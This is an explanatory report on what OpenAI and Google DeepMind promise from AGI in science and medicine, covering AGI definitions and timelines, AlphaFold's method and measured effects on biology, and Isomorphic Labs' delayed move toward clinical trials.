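# What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise from AGI in science and medicine, and how far the promises have been kept

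## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are building, and why

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and earlier made AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking or work. Both give new science and medicine as a main reason for building it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has spoken of ending disease within about a decade.

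### Who owns the two companies

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reviewed the mission statements OpenAI filed with the US tax authorities. The earliest ones gave its aim as advancing "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Computing power cost far more than donors would give, so OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company.

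OpenAI completed that change in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. As of February 2026, the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of it, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, so Gioino confuses ownership with control in describing it as having given up 74% of its control.

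The mission statement also changed in the filing for 2024, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" or the line about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. OpenAI replied that it had changed the words to serve the same goal. It had been using almost the same words in another document since 2018, which weakens Ebrahim's inference from the wording. But he also argues that it is hard to hold a board to account for safety if safety isn't in the mission.

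DeepMind's ownership is simpler than OpenAI's. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. It is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so most of its research budget comes from advertising. In 2021 Alphabet spun off Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that builds on AlphaFold, and put Hassabis in charge.

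On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and nobody now holds the title of DeepMind CEO.

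The new posts leave Hassabis with AGI strategy, the scientific uses of AI and more time for Isomorphic. That fits his interests, as he had told staff that AGI was close, but Google also had commercial reasons for a reshuffle. The next flagship Gemini model was months late and several senior researchers had left. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced at the same time that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, which intends to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor in that company as well.

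### Three meanings of AGI

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018 and still keeps on its website, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies if it can do most paid work better than people, without someone directing every step. It does not have to think in a particular way or be able to make discoveries.

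Hassabis means something more demanding by AGI. According to *It's Soon* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. On this view, a system that could do nearly all paid work but could never come up with a new scientific idea would fall short. Hassabis has proposed testing for that ability by seeing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

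Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use in the 2000s, uses a lower threshold, which he calls "Minimal AGI". This is an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He distinguishes it from full AGI, which would also be able to do what only exceptional people can, such as develop a new theory in physics.

The promises about science depend heavily on which definition of AGI is used. A typical person has never designed a drug or proved a new theorem, so Minimal AGI could arrive without producing any new medicine. AGI as the Charter defines it could too, because the definition covers only "most" work and research is a small share of paid work. Only Hassabis's definition requires scientific discovery. People who agree about what current models can do can also disagree about whether AGI exists if they use different definitions.

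### The reasons they give

DeepMind's founding aim has barely changed in sixteen years. Hassabis describes it as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." The reasoning is that human intelligence produced every past discovery, so anyone who can build intelligence has a tool for all the remaining problems. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis has wanted since childhood to build AI that can answer fundamental scientific questions, and that he would use AGI first on physics, alongside human scientists. On curing cancer, he sees "hard things, but not impossible things". Nolan reports that Hassabis regards drug discovery, which is Isomorphic's business, as the top application of AI for human health.

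Solving intelligence would lead to solving "everything else" only if a shortage of intelligence is what holds science back. If the obstacle is the time that experiments take, missing data, or money, then a very clever machine would help less than promised. DeepMind's own history also doesn't quite fit the order of the two steps. It solved part of "everything else" first with AlphaFold, which is not generally intelligent and for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

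OpenAI came to science later, at least in its statements of principle. The Charter commits the company to making sure that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't name any benefits, scientific or medical. Altman (2026) makes the link to science in *Our principles*, which OpenAI published on April 26, 2026. One of the five principles is "universal prosperity", which Altman expects to come about when OpenAI gives everyone easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power. People then find new ways to create value and improve the quality of life, "especially with discovery of new science". In Altman's account, the discoveries come from a great many people using cheap AI, whereas Hassabis pictures a laboratory choosing a problem and applying AGI to it.

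The April principles don't mention medicine. The closest Altman comes to biology is a warning that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. In the passage on prosperity, he defends OpenAI's spending, writing that the company's belief in universal prosperity drives things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small. The promise of new science is therefore part of the case for that spending, which is a reason to look closely at the results.

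It does seem to have affected where the money goes. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of Altman's August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said OpenAI had dropped good products, among them the video generator Sora and the web browser Atlas, to concentrate its scarce computing power and staff on general intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure. He also admitted that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he now thought he had underestimated how long businesses and people take to change their habits. He said he still clicks through email and copies and pastes by hand, although OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could do much of it for him.

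### How the word and the dates have moved

OpenAI uses the word AGI much less than it used to. The word occurs twelve times in the Charter and twice in the April 2026 principles, which are about twice as long. Altman doesn't define it there.

OpenAI's 2026 principles omit a commitment from its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the principles, Altman writes of periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems. The Charter is still posted, so the older pledge formally stands, but applying it would require an agreed definition of AGI and an agreed forecast, and OpenAI has neither. By June, in its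 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) was repeating its AGI mission while asking the US government to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement rather than towards AGI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same.

Altman has criticized the term AGI for some time. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling it "not a super-useful term" in a television interview that summer, and in 2026, on the podcast *Sources*, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Yet in the same conversation, Information Age reported, he suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He also said on a July podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese write-up, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August he told Heath (2026), for *TIME*'s *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, that OpenAI would have what he calls AGI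 internally by the end of 2026.

These statements can all be sincere, because someone can find the term "AGI" useless and still believe that machines will soon be as capable as it once implied. But the forecast to *TIME* is nearly impossible for an outsider to check, because it concerns Altman's own idea of AGI and a system that OpenAI need not release.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less guarded when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying, "I think we're there."

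A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, a technology site, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The trigger had been in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. While that clause was in force, announcing AGI would have had commercial consequences. By September 2026 it no longer carried those consequences, and Siegler thinks AGI is a marketing term and Brockman was using it as one.

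Whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition depends on the wording. Constantin defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a looser phrase that OpenAI has also used, and one could reasonably argue that Astra meets it. The Charter's definition is harder to meet, and by that definition Brockman's claim goes beyond the evidence OpenAI presented with it. Much economically valuable work is physical, and in July Altman still expected robots to be two to three years away from catching on with the public as ChatGPT did. For office work, the evidence at the launch consisted of demonstrations and test scores. One expert objected in Information Age that a high benchmark score establishes good performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself establish that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

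DeepMind has kept the same definition of AGI, but Hassabis now expects it sooner. Through most of 2025 he said that AGI was five to ten years off, which meant about 2030 to 2035. Earlier in 2026, according to Kanchwala, he was giving three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031, and by October it was two to three years, or late 2028 to 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His earliest date has come forward by a year or two and his latest by about six, so he has mainly stopped believing in the slow scenarios. Kanchwala notes, however, that other outlets reported longer windows from his appearances at Davos and at a summit in India early in the year. Legg has long given even odds of Minimal AGI by 2028.

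OpenAI expects AGI two or three years earlier than DeepMind does, but their different definitions can account for much of that gap. Brockman was describing a model that does a wide range of professional tasks on a computer, while Hassabis is waiting for one that has every important cognitive ability, including the ability to make a major discovery.

### Models, agents and drug trials

Much of the argument about these promises is about what kind of AI did the work. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, on huge amounts of text, computer code and images, and the same model can then draft a contract, fix a program or explain an immunology paper. A specialised scientific model learns from data about one kind of problem and can solve only that kind. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it can't summarise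 an article about the protein. Specialised models can be extremely accurate where scientists have already collected plenty of good data and can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A general-purpose model can also run a specialised one and interpret its output. A specialised model's success is much stronger evidence that AI helps science than that science needs AGI.

An agent is a general-purpose model that works through a task in many steps. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model reads the goal and chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) describes Astra as operating browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, so nobody has to build a special connection to each one. Fried lists examples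 from OpenAI that include laying out a printed circuit board and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Research is also a long chain of steps, which is why both companies expect so much from agents. Mistakes accumulate, however. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches an error, it will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). An agent that checks its own work can do far better, so its reliability depends heavily on whether the task allows for checking.

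In medicine, AI helps mainly at the start of the process. Researchers choose a promising molecule, called a drug candidate, and test it in cells and animals to see whether it is safe enough to give to people. If the regulator agrees (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration), clinical trials begin. In Phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that doctors can study its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, to prove that it works. The company then submits the results to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. Getting from the first trial to approval commonly takes around ten years, and roughly nine in ten of the candidates that enter Phase 1 are never approved.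 More fail in Phase 2 than in any other phase, often because a drug that worked in animals does little for patients. Better AI might supply better candidates sooner, but trials remain the slowest step, because doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects and sometimes withdraw a drug years after it went on sale.

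## AlphaFold, the result DeepMind's promise rests on

AlphaFold is DeepMind's best evidence that AI can solve a problem that scientists had failed to solve for decades, and biologists around the world now use it.

### The protein-structure problem

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell, such as speeding up chemical reactions, carrying signals, copying DNA and holding tissues together. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred, drawn from 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to know the shape of the place where a drug might fit.

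Researchers can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from an organism's DNA, but finding the protein's shape is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, for example, they make the protein in quantity, purify it, grow it into a crystal and work out the shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. One structure costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. Even a large US programme that streamlined the process solved the structures of fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins. After five decades, biologists had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins. That was less than 0.1% of the sequences in their databases, according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

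Calculating the shape from the sequence would avoid all this work, and researchers had been trying since the 1970s. A chain of 100 amino acids can take more than 10^100 shapes, so no computer can try them all. Researchers also lacked a scoring rule good enough to tell the right shape from similar wrong ones. Simulating the physics worked only for small proteins. Copying the known shape of a close relative worked well, but many proteins had no such relative.

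### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

DeepMind's first AlphaFold beat its competitors in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough to replace experiments, so the team redesigned it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, AlphaFold 2.

The program begins by searching databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein, mostly from other species. It lines them up in a table, with one protein in each row and one position along the chain in each column. This table contains clues about shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, as *Starting at Go* explains, even if they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, a smaller partner may restore the fit. So if positions 12 and 80 change together in species after species,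 they probably touch. If biologists have solved the structure of a relative, the program can use that too.

A network called the Evoformer then works on the table of aligned sequences together with a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions describing how the two relate in space. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, which run one after another. In each block, patterns in the sequences update the pair table, and the pair table affects which parts of the sequences the network compares next.

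The pair table also has to be consistent with itself, because not every set of distances can exist in three-dimensional space. For any three positions i, j and k, the distances must satisfy d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k). If i and k are each 5 ångströms from j, they can be at most 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The designers arranged the updates in triangles, so that the entries for two sides help to correct the entry for the third, but they didn't impose the rule outright.

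Next, a structure module turns the tables into 3D coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point. Over several rounds it moves and rotates them, and it also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. Neighbouring pieces can separate, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest of the chain. At the end, a standard physics program repairs the bonds, which makes the chemistry plausible but doesn't make the overall shape more accurate.

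The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. The competition version made four passes, or 192 blocks. Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to show the predicted shape after each block. The network found the right shape for one bacterial protein within the first few blocks, but for a small protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all 192 blocks.

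AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains published after the training data ended and found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and actual accuracy. With these scores, a biologist can rely on the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the rest.

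The team trained the network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They then used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new network on the most confident predictions together with the experimental structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 of Google's AI processor cores, far less computing than today's general-purpose models require. The program still depends heavily on evolutionary information from related protein sequences, and its accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 of them.

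### The blind test, the database and the Nobel Prize

Structure prediction has an unusually good test, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, the organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. They give entrants only the sequences, so nobody can tune a program to the answers.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the overall ranking, a sum across targets, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 92.1. AlphaFold 2 also led by a wide margin on difficult proteins. On the 23 targets that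 entrants had to model without a usable template, it averaged 0.84 and Baker's group 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*.

The results were so good that the judges were suspicious. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* quotes one of them, Nick Grishin, as saying that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Another judge, Andrei Lupas, had X-ray data on a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed for years to determine. The laboratory solved it with the help of AlphaFold 2's prediction, which could not have come from a leaked answer because none existed yet. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains. That is a narrower claim than "solving protein folding", since AlphaFold predicts a chain's final shape and not how the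 chain folds into it.

DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021, along with a free database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database passed 200 million predictions in 2022 and now has more than 240 million, compared with about 227,000 experimental records in the Protein Data Bank, according to *AlphaFind v2*. The database also needs upkeep. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the current reference sequences, because biologists had revised the sequences after DeepMind made the predictions.

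Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half went to Baker for designing new proteins. *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) reported that AlphaFold 2 had more than two million users in 190 countries. Hassabis and Jumper received their share for predicting protein structures, and the award didn't require that any medicine had come from the work.

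### AlphaFold 3 and what is still missing

Most proteins work by binding to other molecules, such as other proteins, DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts how these fit together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the old structure module suited only amino acids, so the team replaced it with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. During training, they added random noise to the positions of atoms and had the network predict the true positions. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. The method works on atoms directly, so it can handle almost any molecule.

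Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. It placed the small molecule correctly far more often than standard docking software did, even though only the docking software was given the protein's solved structure. Unlike AlphaFold 2, which anyone may use, AlphaFold 3 is available only for non-commercial research.

The CASP organisers tested the field again in 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that most predictions for single proteins already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. AlphaFold 3 did only modestly better than AlphaFold 2. For small molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, so roughly half its predictions were accurate enough to help a chemist decide what to make next.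 But these proteins were well-known drug targets, with related structures in the archive. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which such methods did far worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and small molecule.

Proteins also change shape, but AlphaFold mostly predicts a single shape. The human protein cereblon, for example, has an open shape on its own and a closed shape when certain drugs bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. In the 2024 competition, ten targets had several distinct shapes. The judges counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

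Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these as long, loose ribbons with low confidence, which is a useful warning. AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces a false compact structure instead, because it uses a diffusion model, which generates plausible-looking structures even where there is no fixed shape to predict. Training it on earlier AlphaFold predictions greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

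Biologists can't tell from a structure alone what the protein does in the body, or whether blocking it would help a patient. Knowing the structure doesn't give them a drug either, because a drug has to bind strongly to its target, and entrants in the 2024 competition were poor at predicting binding strength. The best ranking of molecules by strength had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, that means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the entrants the true structures didn't help, so better structure prediction alone won't fix this. Isomorphic has since built a drug-design system, IsoDDE, that also predicts binding strength. Even a molecule that binds well may be toxic or never reach the right tissue.

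### How biology has changed since AlphaFold

Several groups have tried to measure AlphaFold's effect on research. They agree that biologists use it heavily but disagree about how much of the change since 2021 it caused.

The largest estimate of AlphaFold's effect on laboratories comes from the Innovation Growth Lab. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed five million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, as judged by citations, with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers' work as a whole showed no such increase in clinical citations.

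Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its publicity that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see an increase of over 40%" in submissions of novel structures. This claim is stronger than Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's finding. Their figure covers all experimental structures, and they measured novelty separately. They also warn that they can't establish cause and effect. Productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold.

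Hill and Stein, two economists, found that the total number of new experimental structures barely changed after AlphaFold 2 came out. That is consistent with the 45% figure. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised those researchers' output by 45%, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss among normal year-to-year changes.

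The steady total shows that AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments, although many people expected it to. Biologists use its predictions to help with experiments, because X-ray data are much easier to interpret with a rough model of the protein to start from, and AlphaFold can supply one. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that for proteins with no solved close relative, the share of structures that researchers solved from a starting model rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of 2024, more than half used one from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein add that some experiments may continue because established scientists prefer the work they trained for.

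Hill and Stein's strongest evidence concerns research outside structural biology. Of about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for those, but it was often the first detailed picture anyone had of the other 92%. Hill and Stein compared research on the two groups before and after the release, leaving out papers that report structures. Research on proteins without an earlier experimental structure rose by 16–25% relative to research on those with one, and by more than 35% by 2024. This design is more convincing than a comparison of users with non-users, because it doesn't depend on which scientists chose to adopt AlphaFold.

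They looked for the same pattern in early drug research, using a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to proteins. They found no increase for the newly predicted proteins in the first three years. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their results private, so they could have missed a modest effect. Biologists may also need to learn what a protein does before a company will pay to target it. AlphaFold's clearest measured benefit so far is to basic research.

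Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led experimenters to study less familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues tracked 245,396 experimental structures and measured the share of projects that studied a protein family new to the archive. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold 2 the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly. For a protein with confident predictions along its whole length, new structures rose by 41% and follow-up work on already solved proteins by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and entirely new kinds of fold became rarer.

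The studies disagree partly because of their methods. Sun and colleagues assume that the old decline would have continued in a straight line, so if it was about to level off anyway, they have overestimated AlphaFold's effect. But they also found the change concentrated among proteins with confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures, so method doesn't explain the whole disagreement. This matters for future AI as well as for biology, because if laboratories keep adding detail to familiar proteins, the next generation of models will have little data about unfamiliar ones to learn from.

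The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities increase their share of papers in top journals. Hill and Stein cite work by the economist Yu, which found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it and that the gap in citations widened.

### Which problems suit this approach

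In his Nobel lecture and other talks, Hassabis has given three criteria for a problem that suits this kind of AI. The problem should have a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective that a computer can score, and either plenty of data or an accurate, efficient simulator to generate more. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give almost the same conditions when they explain AlphaFold's success.

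Predicting the shape of a single protein meets all three. A protein has far too many possible shapes to search one by one. The objective is to get each atom as close as possible to its measured position. The data were already in the Protein Data Bank, where thousands of laboratories had deposited their results for free use. Reproducing 130,000 structures at $100,000 each would cost $13 billion. DeepMind supplied the method but didn't have to pay for the archive, and few other fields have one like it.

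RNA is a good test of the criteria because it fails only the one about data. RNA molecules are chains that carry genetic messages and do other jobs in the cell, and many fold into shapes. The number of possible shapes is again enormous, and CASP scores predictions in much the same way as for proteins. But the Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. In that year's competition, deep learning did no better than traditional methods on RNA, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is the most likely reason, though they say RNA may also be harder to predict.

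The criteria don't specify how much data is enough, which limits their use as a forecast. The Protein Data Bank was already large in 2018, when the first AlphaFold fell short, and DeepMind needed a better design to exploit that data. Many important questions in medicine also lack a suitable objective. For example, no computer can quickly score whether a drug will help patients over five years. To keep his larger promises, Hassabis therefore needs either a way to turn such questions into problems that meet the criteria or an AI that can solve them as they are, which is one reason he wants AGI.

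### Later specialised models

DeepMind has built several more models on this pattern, including one that proposes new crystals. AlphaGenome, which it announced in June 2025, takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how changing a letter would affect the activity of nearby genes. This could help explain the roughly 98% of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins, where many disease-linked variations lie. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best other models on nearly all of the 26 measures. It has trouble with DNA that controls a gene from very far away, and DeepMind hasn't validated it for interpreting an individual person's genome.

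The weather models have had a more direct practical test, because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. GraphCast (2023) was trained on about four decades of past weather. It beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GenCast (2024), which gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, beat the equivalent European system on 97% of 1,320 measures. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a newer DeepMind model predicted storms' positions five days ahead with less than half the average error of the main US government model. These systems still rely on traditional forecasting centres to combine satellite, balloon and ground measurements into the estimate of current conditions that each forecast starts from.

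## Isomorphic Labs and its first clinical trials

Hassabis hopes to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines through Isomorphic Labs. The company said in written evidence to the UK Parliament that its mission is to use AI "to one day solve all disease". In January 2025, Hassabis said that its AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. None were in clinical trials as of November 17, 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

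### How the date moved

Hassabis made the forecast cautiously, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ranger (2025), in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, quotes him as saying that Isomorphic would "hopefully" have some drugs in trials by the end of the year, and "that's the plan". Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, sounded confident in July 2025. He told Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, that the next big milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings" and that the company was getting very close.

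No clinical trial had begun by the end of 2025. Back in Davos on January 20, 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay. In May, according to Quartz (2026), he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which Isomorphic had since begun. On that account he had kept his promise, though with tests on cells and animals.

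The explanation isn't very convincing. Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* quotes him as saying "clinical trials" on the panel, and Murdoch was plainly talking about human trials six months later. Hassabis may have mixed up the two terms on stage, but the company was preparing for human trials at the time.

Since then Isomorphic has become vaguer about dates. Max Jaderberg, who succeeded Murdoch as president, told a London audience in April 2026 that the company was gearing up for human studies but gave no firm date, Mugglehead reports. In late May Hassabis declined to give Fortune (2026) a timeline, saying only that "a bunch of our programs" were in pre-clinical work and going very well. In the funding announcement of November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) quotes him on "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The announcement doesn't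 name the first candidate or say when a person might take it. (ISM8969, an AI-designed compound that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for human testing in January 2026, belongs to a different company, Insilico Medicine (2026).)

The end-of-2026 target is now in doubt too. The US FDA normally has 30 days to object to a proposed first trial, so by early December it is almost too late to apply and start within the year. Isomorphic could still meet the target if it has already applied without announcing it, or if it starts in a country with a quicker procedure.

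A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development. Conventional companies commonly take around five years from choosing a target to starting a first trial, and Isomorphic is five years old and had to build its software first. But Hassabis has promised to be much faster than that. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he would like discovery to take months instead of years within "the next couple of years", or by about late 2027. The delay occurred before human trials, in the part of the process that AI is supposed to shorten. Some of that work is hard to speed up, since animal safety studies take months and the drug has to be manufactured to a medical standard. Isomorphic hasn't said which step took longer than planned, so the delay is weak evidence about its AI either way.

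### From a protein's shape to a drug

AlphaFold gives a drug designer the shape of a protein, but most of the work comes after that. Hassabis told the 2025 Davos panel that structure prediction was just one piece of the puzzle.

Designers of a small-molecule drug, such as aspirin, first look for a pocket, a hollow in a protein where a molecule can sit and change what the protein does. Some pockets, called cryptic pockets, open only when a suitable molecule binds, so a structure of the protein alone doesn't show them. Finding one can make a drug possible for a protein that chemists had given up on.

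Next, the designers need molecules to try. Chemists estimate that about 10^60 molecules could in principle be small-molecule drugs. In the traditional method, high-throughput screening, machines test a fixed collection of 100,000 to a billion compounds, which is at most one in 10^51 of the possibilities. The few compounds that bind usually bind weakly, and chemists spend years modifying them. A generative model generates new molecules instead of picking from a collection, but the designers need a way to score each one without making it in a laboratory.

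One score is binding strength, which chemists measure with the dissociation constant, K. This is the concentration of free drug at which half the copies of the protein have a drug molecule attached. At concentration C, the occupied share is C/(C + K). If a patient's cells contain 10 nanomoles of free drug per litre, a drug with a K of 1 nanomole per litre will occupy 91% of its target, while one with a K of 100 will occupy 9%.

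Binding strength is hard to predict because a small error in the binding energy produces a large error in K. The energy released when the drug binds is −RT ln K, where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K is in moles per litre. At body temperature, a tenfold change in K corresponds to only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, roughly the contribution of one hydrogen bond. The energy released is the small difference between large opposing effects, such as the attraction between drug and protein and the energy needed to push water out of the pocket. A model can therefore get the position of every atom nearly right and still be wrong about K by a factor of ten.

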